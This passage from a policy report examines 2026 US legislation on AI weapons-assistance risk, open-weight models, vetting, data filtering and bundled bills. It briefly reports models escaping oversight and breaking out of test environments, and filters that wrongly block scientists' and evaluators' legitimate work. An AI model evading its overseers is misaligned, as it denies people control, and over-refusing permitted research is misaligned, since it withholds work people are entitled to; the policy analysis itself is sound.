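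Vetting should reduce wrongful blocks because it gives the developer information that isn't in the question. If malicious users are rarer among verified scientists than among the public, a developer can relax the filter for them. But a malicious scientist is more likely to succeed than a malicious beginner. The five worrying cases that Anthropic reported in September 2026 all involved scientists, so a university address can't be the only check. OpenAI's terms include no deadline for a decision and no figure for how many applicants succeed, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge how well the vetting works.

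### Why nobody can recall an open-weight model

Anthropic could correct Fable 5's filter with an update because it runs the model itself, but a developer that has published a model's weights can't do the same. The classifiers that produce most refusals run on a company's servers and aren't part of the weights. The model's trained refusals come with the weights, but anyone with the skill to retrain the model can change them.

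Developers can still attach conditions to a download. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) explain in *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* that people must accept a use policy before downloading the Apertus models, which were built by two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre. This requirement also lets the team send those users updates. But a malicious user can accept the policy and ignore it.

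A law can therefore effectively ban open models without mentioning them. For example, a statute might require developers to watch for weapons assistance, cut off users who seek it, and keep safeguards working for as long as anyone uses the model. A company that sells access to its model could comply at some expense, but an open developer could comply only by not publishing the weights.

An open developer could meet a duty to test before release by testing the model without its safeguards and publishing it only if it offered no serious help with a weapon. But once all models at a certain level of ability fail that test, the duty becomes a ban on publishing them. The laws in California, New York and Illinois avoid this problem for now because they require a plan but let the developer choose the safeguards. If a US state went further and effectively banned publication, the ban's survival would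 depend partly on whether courts treat model weights as speech.

### The case for openness and the case for limits

Open weights let scientists study a model's inner workings or repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model, which is hard to do with a paid service. A laboratory that relied on Claude for protein design could have had its work blocked after moving from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7. Openness also supports competition. Xu and colleagues describe models built in the open by public institutions as "the alternative to dependence on a few providers".

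Open models are also easier to scrutinise independently. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that several organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test questions or passed them to a weaker model. Some testers also held back private questions because Anthropic would have kept a copy for 30 days. Testers can examine an open model without asking permission or showing the developer their questions. A company can give outsiders an unfiltered version of its model, as OpenAI did for SecureBio, but the company then chooses who examines it.

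The main argument for limits is that developers can't recall an open model once they publish it. They have to judge its danger correctly before release, allowing for tools and training that other people will add later. Mistakes also become more serious as models become more capable. Misjudging a model that can barely explain a textbook would do little harm, but if the model outperforms specialists at solving laboratory problems, a mistake could contribute to many deaths.

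Most of the benefits of openness don't require the most capable models. A hospital can summarise its records without a model that outscores virologists, and researchers can learn a lot about how models work from smaller ones. A limit that applied only to models shown to exceed a certain level of danger would preserve most of these benefits. Competition would suffer more, since an open developer confined to weaker models could not challenge the leading developers.

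The Apertus developers had to make this judgement in October 2026 about two models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Xu and colleagues judged both safe to release, and did not consider tests for biological and nuclear weapons a primary concern for medium-sized open-weight models. This is reasonable for models well behind the leaders, but it may not hold for later models of the same size, since even the smallest GPT-5.6 model has OpenAI's "High" rating.

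The state laws on frontier models would not have required the team to test. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of data. The larger Apertus model has 70 billion parameters and trained on about 17 trillion tokens, which comes to about 7 × 10^24 operations. That is a fourteenth of the American states' threshold and also below the EU's.

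### Two gaps in the rules

The first gap is specialised biology models. The Belfer Center report gives as examples AlphaFold 3, which predicts how biological molecules fit together, and Evo 2, which models whole genomes. Such tools are valuable in drug research, and some could also help a skilled person design something dangerous. They usually need far less computing power than a frontier model and they aren't general-purpose, and either is enough to put them outside the state laws. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a separate reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of the general threshold. President Trump rescinded the order in 2025.

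Foreign open-weight models are the other gap. The best open models come from Chinese companies and are some months behind the leading American models. California can't easily penalise a company that has no business there, and it can't remove a file from the internet. But a developer's country is a poor guide to its caution. Weidener and colleagues put the 15 openly harmful requests to each model five times. Of the Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 refused all 75 times and DeepSeek V3.2 refused once. Meta's Llama 3.3, an American model, and Mistral Large 3, a French one, also refused once each.

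These gaps would defeat the restrictions if the aim were to keep certain help from everyone permanently. When an open model can give the same help as a restricted one, the restriction stops only people who don't know about the open model or can't run it. A filter on a leading model is useful mainly for withholding help that no freely available model can give yet.

A delay of some months at each new level of ability is still worth having if governments and companies use the time. DNA makers can improve their screening, for example, and health agencies can prepare for an outbreak. The specialised models also help beginners less than experts, because most take training to use. That protection is weakening because general-purpose models can now operate such tools for people. A frontier model that refuses to do so for a dangerous purpose can still stop a beginner, though an expert could run the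 tool without it.

The same reasoning suggests that developers should block little of what open models already do well, because scientists would lose the help while attackers could get it elsewhere. SB 53 does little to encourage this reasoning, because its exception for publicly available information does not cover information available only from another AI model.

### Better filters and safer training data

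One proposed remedy is to let models reason about a whole task before anyone blocks it. Wintermute and colleagues tested this by asking models to judge whether a task was safe instead of carrying it out. GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly refused between 14.5% and 19.6% of the tasks with hidden hazards, compared with 13% when they just received the task. The improvement is small and uncertain, because the companies' filters blocked so many requests that few were left for the models to judge.

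Filtering hazardous material out of the training data suits open-weight models better, because the protection comes with the weights. In 2025 EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute trained small language models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without dual-use biology texts. The filtered models knew much less about those subjects and did about as well on unrelated tasks. They also resisted later training on the missing material much better than models whose developers had added safeguards after training. But they could still use the material if someone supplied it, so filtering protects less against someone who already has the relevant papers.

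Data filtering also hinders science in a way that vetted access can't fix, because an approved virologist still gets a model that hasn't learned virology. Evo 2's developers left the genomes of viruses that infect people, animals and plants out of its training data. As a result, the model predicts those viruses poorly, which makes it less useful to both attackers and vaccine developers.

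## Why do bills aimed at this risk still stall?

In 2024 California nearly made developers legally responsible for preventing their AI from helping with weapons of mass destruction. Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 passed the state Senate 32–1 in May and the Assembly by a wide margin in August. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, and none of the three state laws that followed imposes such a strict duty.

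### What SB 1047 would have required

The bill covered models whose training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. Before training such a model, a developer had to secure it against theft, add a way to shut it down and write a safety plan. Before releasing it, the developer had to test whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm". Critical harms included mass casualties from a CBRN weapon. They also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from some cyberattacks or from crimes a model committed with little human oversight.

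SB 1047 would have required developers to take "reasonable care" to prevent these harms and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of one. Reasonable care is the usual standard in negligence cases, where a court asks what a careful company would have done. Under this standard, unlike under SB 53, a company could have followed its own plan perfectly and still broken the law because the plan was careless.

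The penalties were also much larger than SB 53's maximum of $1 million. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, those limits would be $10 million and $30 million.

### What its opponents objected to

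Supporters relied heavily on the weapons example. In September 2024, more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies urged Newsom to sign the bill, naming "expanded access to biological weapons" among the dangers. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it, and so did Elon Musk, even though it would probably have covered his AI company. Supporters could point out that the large developers had already promised governments to test for such dangers.

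Anthropic first asked for changes to the bill. In August Wiener dropped a proposed state agency for frontier models, lowered the standard from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Anthropic then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

OpenAI, Google, Meta, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and eight Democratic members of Congress from California opposed the bill, but they did not defend weapons assistance. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, objected that the bill would discourage developers from releasing open models by holding them responsible for misuse they couldn't predict. The shutdown duty applied only to copies under the developer's control, which answered part of her complaint. But the duty of care extended to altered versions, which the developer of an open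 model can't control.

OpenAI argued that national security was a matter for Congress. Wiener replied that the company had not criticised any particular provision of his bill. The eight members of Congress came closest to disputing the bill's aim of preventing help with weapons, because they doubted the evidence that models posed such a danger. That was a fair criticism in August 2024, given the early trials, but later uplift studies have made it harder to sustain.

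### Newsom's reasons

In his veto message, Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur". He objected mainly to the bill's focus on the largest and most expensive models. He thought this could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill set strict standards for even the simplest uses of a large model.

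The point about specialised models has some merit in biology, but it can't have been the deciding reason for the veto, because a year later Newsom signed SB 53, which also focuses on the largest models and companies. The important difference is that SB 53 has no duty of reasonable care and no ban on releasing a dangerous model. After the veto, Newsom had also asked a group of experts, including Li, to advise him, and their 2025 report gave lawmakers a case for starting with transparency.

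New York's legislature passed a similar ban in June 2025 as part of the RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December on condition that the legislature later pass agreed changes, as is common in New York. The changes removed the ban and cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. The Act takes effect in January 2027, so the ban never applied to anyone.

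The campaign against the RAISE Act also avoided the subject of weapons. In November 2025, Leading the Future, a political fund backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, chose the bill's Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores, as its first target. It argued that a patchwork of state laws would slow American progress.

### The White House and the states

President Trump made the same complaint. Overriding state law with federal law, known as preemption, usually requires an act of Congress, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that tried to discourage state laws by other means. It told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge those laws in court, threatened to withhold federal broadband money from some states, and asked his advisers to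 draft a federal law that would override state AI laws. The draft was to spare state laws on child safety and a few other subjects, but the order did not list catastrophic risk among them.

The administration's next major order dealt directly with dangerous models but concentrated on hacking. Under the order of 2 June 2026, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) describe in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, agencies develop a classified test of models' cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before a wider release, followed by a release to selected "trusted partners". The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

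A model that was excellent at biology but mediocre at hacking would not qualify under this test. The same few companies lead in both fields, so officials will probably also see the models that matter for biology. But the order sets no threshold for weapons assistance, even though politicians agree on that danger more than on any other.

The review also became less voluntary than it looked on paper. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, says OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the administration approved a broad launch in July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 had also needed approval before it returned to some customers. A company that depends on the government's goodwill can hardly refuse such a request. In August, Democratic senators argued in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026)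 that a rigorous and predictable review "requires a statutory framework".

Trump did not want such a bill. In mid-September, after employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had publicly warned about their companies' products, he called the alarm a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Two weeks later he signed a voluntary accord with six companies on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The title uses "super intelligence" because another order replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with it (The White House, 2026, *Fact Sheet*).

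The six companies are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. They have until 31 December to hire outside auditors, and until January to set control standards and arrange board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Legislation could not have achieved this as quickly. But the accord is voluntary, so a company that missed the deadline would not be breaking the law.

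### Two House proposals

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, its main requirements are that developers with revenues above $500 million publish a safety framework, issue reports before releasing new models, and report accidents to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department. Developers would still decide for themselves whether a model was too dangerous to release.

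In exchange for these duties, the draft would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, while Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called preempting state laws a "non-starter".

Obernolte and Trahan then made the part on frontier models a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, and introduced it on 23 July with two more Republicans and two more Democrats. One of those four was Scott Peters, who had signed the 2024 letter against SB 1047. In the Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Peters praised the new bill for setting uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork". He could oppose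 a state bill and support a federal one on the same danger without contradicting himself.

The July bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model. The text from the U.S. House of Representatives sets out the steps:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination that a model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk" and issues a provisional order, which lasts up to 45 days. The company normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent.
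2. The company has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The Secretary has to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order.
3. A final order needs a written finding with reasons. It lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding.
4. The company can then go to a federal court in Washington, which can overturn the order only if it is unlawful, arbitrary or an abuse of discretion.

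The company would have to obey the order until a judge considered the evidence, which could take about six weeks. The order could also cover models the company used only internally.

The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, this requires only the risk to be present, so a model on sale today that could help a beginner make a weapon would qualify even if nobody was known to be planning an attack. A developer would answer that this reading makes "imminent" almost meaningless. But a standard that required evidence of a coming attack could be impossible to meet, because officials will rarely know that a particular person is about to attack. Which reading applies determines whether Commerce could act on test results alone.

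Section 9 would stop states from imposing new transparency, audit or incident-reporting duties on developers for catastrophic risk. The Office of Congresswoman Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the section's targets. Section 9 would not affect laws that protect children, rules on states' own use of AI, or general laws such as negligence law.

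*FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), welcomed parts of the bill but objected that its preemption of state law would start at once and never expire. The immediate start is a serious problem because developers would have up to a year to publish their first federal framework and undergo their first audit. For months, there could be no state or federal requirement to have a plan for preventing weapons assistance. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) still described the preemption as lasting three years, but the sponsors' summary mentions no end date, which supports ARI's reading.

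ARI also objected that the developer would be the first to decide whether to release a risky model, weighing its benefits against the danger. The Secretary could intervene only after that decision, or after learning of the danger some other way. For the largest developers, a licensed outside assessor would have to warn the Secretary within 72 hours of finding an imminent risk.

### The Senate talks and Anthropic's draft

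In September, senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating their own bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report on its terms. Developers would have a duty of care to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, much as SB 1047 had proposed. The government could block certain models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge those decisions in federal court. Federal law would override state AI laws. The negotiators had not published any text or settled how much power the government would have and who would run the tests.

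Cruz said the talks were about catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats, but this didn't win over the sceptics. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI was the talks' strongest supporter, while Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups worried that the result would let the industry police itself. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, opposed preempting state laws if the federal standard was weak. In a letter of 16 September published by ARI (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups asked the Senate for government-set standards, compulsory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further.

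Anthropic had been circulating its own draft bill, which Politico published in October. Under the draft, the government could block a model only over a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm above SB 53's thresholds for casualties and damage. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), which repeats Politico's account, lists the causes of such harm as a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. If that list is complete, the government could not block a model for helping someone make a chemical or nuclear weapon.

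The draft differed most from the FRONTIER Act in who decides whether to block a model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, explains that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court first. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to outside evaluators, and would have to consider the harm a blocking order could do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety group, pointed out that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

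This would matter in a case about weapons assistance, because the evidence on uplift is mixed. Under the FRONTIER Act, a court would decide only whether the Secretary's reading of that evidence was reasonable, while Anthropic's draft would require a judge with no scientific training to weigh the studies independently. The draft would also override state laws, much like the FRONTIER Act, let evaluators certify themselves, and stop states from suspending a model over catastrophic risk.

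Anthropic said the draft reflected proposals it had been making since June. Hashim thinks the company wrote it to protect itself after suffering from a capricious government. An official who can block any model by declaring it dangerous can also use that power to punish a company he dislikes, so there is a reasonable case for involving a judge. But an emergency order followed by quick court review would also limit abuse, and it would keep a dangerous model off the market while the court decided. After the criticism, Anthropic said the wording on preemption was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

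### The bills of late 2026

By December the proposals had become stricter. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to show that an advanced model is safe and get approval before releasing it. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Like the MONITOR Act, it relies on independent organisations to check models.

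The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used or released them. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI could also require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy outlined the bill in November and released a draft text on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The emergency powers would start almost immediately, but most other provisions would take 18 months.

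| Proposal | Who decides that a model is too dangerous? | What has to be shown? | State laws on frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft, June | The developer | No federal test for blocking a model | Overridden for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July | The developer first, then the Secretary of Commerce | A present or impending catastrophic risk | Overridden on transparency, audits and incident reports |
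| Senate talks, September | The government, with a challenge in court | Undecided | Overridden |
| Anthropic's draft, October | A federal judge | A foreseeable, imminent risk from a listed cause | Overridden, with no state power to suspend models |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | The government, with independent organisations checking models | No binding federal safety standard | Stronger laws survive |
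| MONITOR Act | A regulator, before each release | That the model merits approval | Stronger laws survive |
| SAFE AI Act draft | The Secretary of Commerce | Failure to meet federal standards, or unacceptable danger | Stronger laws survive |

### Why none of them had passed

As of early December 2026, none of these proposals had become law. Preemption had been the hardest part to settle. Developers and many Republicans saw a single national rule as the main reason to accept federal regulation at all. Safety groups and many Democrats feared trading existing state laws for federal ones that might be weaker. Some conservatives also objected to the federal government overruling the states.

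Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so sponsors need support from both parties (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). The SAFE AI Act had one Republican sponsor. Removing preemption made the revised FRONTIER Act more acceptable to safety groups, but Obernolte had not signed on. Trahan said they were still talking.

Congressional leaders were also in no hurry. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that AI companies "can self-regulate", and the House then left for a six-week recess. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Members had also divided their efforts among rival proposals. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wanted the Energy Department to test advanced models, while Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran wanted to require a "kill switch"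 and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns.

The White House had another reason to resist the July bill. The bill would have made the new emergency procedure the only way for any federal official, "including the President", to restrict a model over imminent catastrophic risk. Trump would have had to give up some of his informal control and accept deadlines, written reasons and court review.

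The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then lapses. Democrats will control the next Congress, according to Hashim and colleagues, which improves the prospects of bills that leave state laws alone. But Trump can veto them, and overriding a veto requires a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

### One bill for several dangers

SB 1047, the state laws and most of the federal proposals cover weapons assistance together with cyberattacks and loss of control, in which a model evades the people who are supposed to control it. Legislators call this bundling, and it can help or hurt a bill depending on how strongly people feel about each part.

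Suppose a senator values a rule on weapons assistance at +3 and a power to slow down AI research at -2. She would reject the power alone but accept a bill containing both, because the total is +1. A colleague who values the rule equally but puts the power at -5 would reject the whole bill. Adding a disputed measure gains a sponsor votes only if more legislators would back the bill because of it than would reject the bill because of it.

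A bill that bundles several dangers can still pass. SB 53 covers all three dangers and became law, while SB 1047 covered similar ones and failed, so the strength of the duties seems to have mattered more than the number of dangers. In Congress, the most damaging addition has been preemption, which is not a safety measure. The old ban on bomb-making instructions also did better in the Senate by itself than when it put a larger bill at risk.

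Some critics say the weapons example is used to justify much wider control. In 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of rival companies of spreading fear to get rules that would suppress open models. The criticism has some basis, since a voter who hears that a bill will stop chatbots from helping terrorists may not realise that it also requires a licence for every advanced model. Congress probably wouldn't need a power to limit how fast capabilities grow if weapons assistance were the only concern.

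Supporters can reply that the same safeguards often serve several purposes. A stolen model without its filters could help a poisoner or a hacker, so securing models against theft protects against both. A regulator also needs only one system for receiving incident reports and one set of rules to keep auditors independent. Three separate laws would make companies do much of the same work three times.

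| Measure | Weapons assistance | Cyberattacks | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting model weights from theft | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| Testing models | Needs biology and chemistry tests | Needs hacking tests | Needs tests before internal use |
| Filters and checks on users | Helps | Helps against human attackers | Does little |
| Limits on how fast capabilities grow | Helps indirectly | Helps indirectly | Main purpose |
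| Synthesis screening | Helps, for biology | Does nothing | Does little |

The reply works well for theft protection, incident reports and audits, which are most of what the state laws require. It is weaker for licensing and limits on growth, which need their own justification. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act have mostly offered one. Their statement announcing the outline described models that break out of test environments and hack other companies, and did not mention weapons of mass destruction. The coalition that wrote to the Senate also relied on recent incidents of models escaping oversight. In contrast, Cruz put biological and nuclear threats first in 2026, while negotiating a bill that safety groups thought too weak. Lawmakers can therefore use the weapons example to win support for a light rule as easily as for a strict one.

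A separate bill on weapons assistance would show more clearly who objects to what. It might also pass more easily, as California's law on synthesis screening did, because a narrow bill gives opponents less to attack. But it would still have to compete for time on the floor. The federal screening bill is just as narrow, and it moved slowly through Congress despite its broad support.
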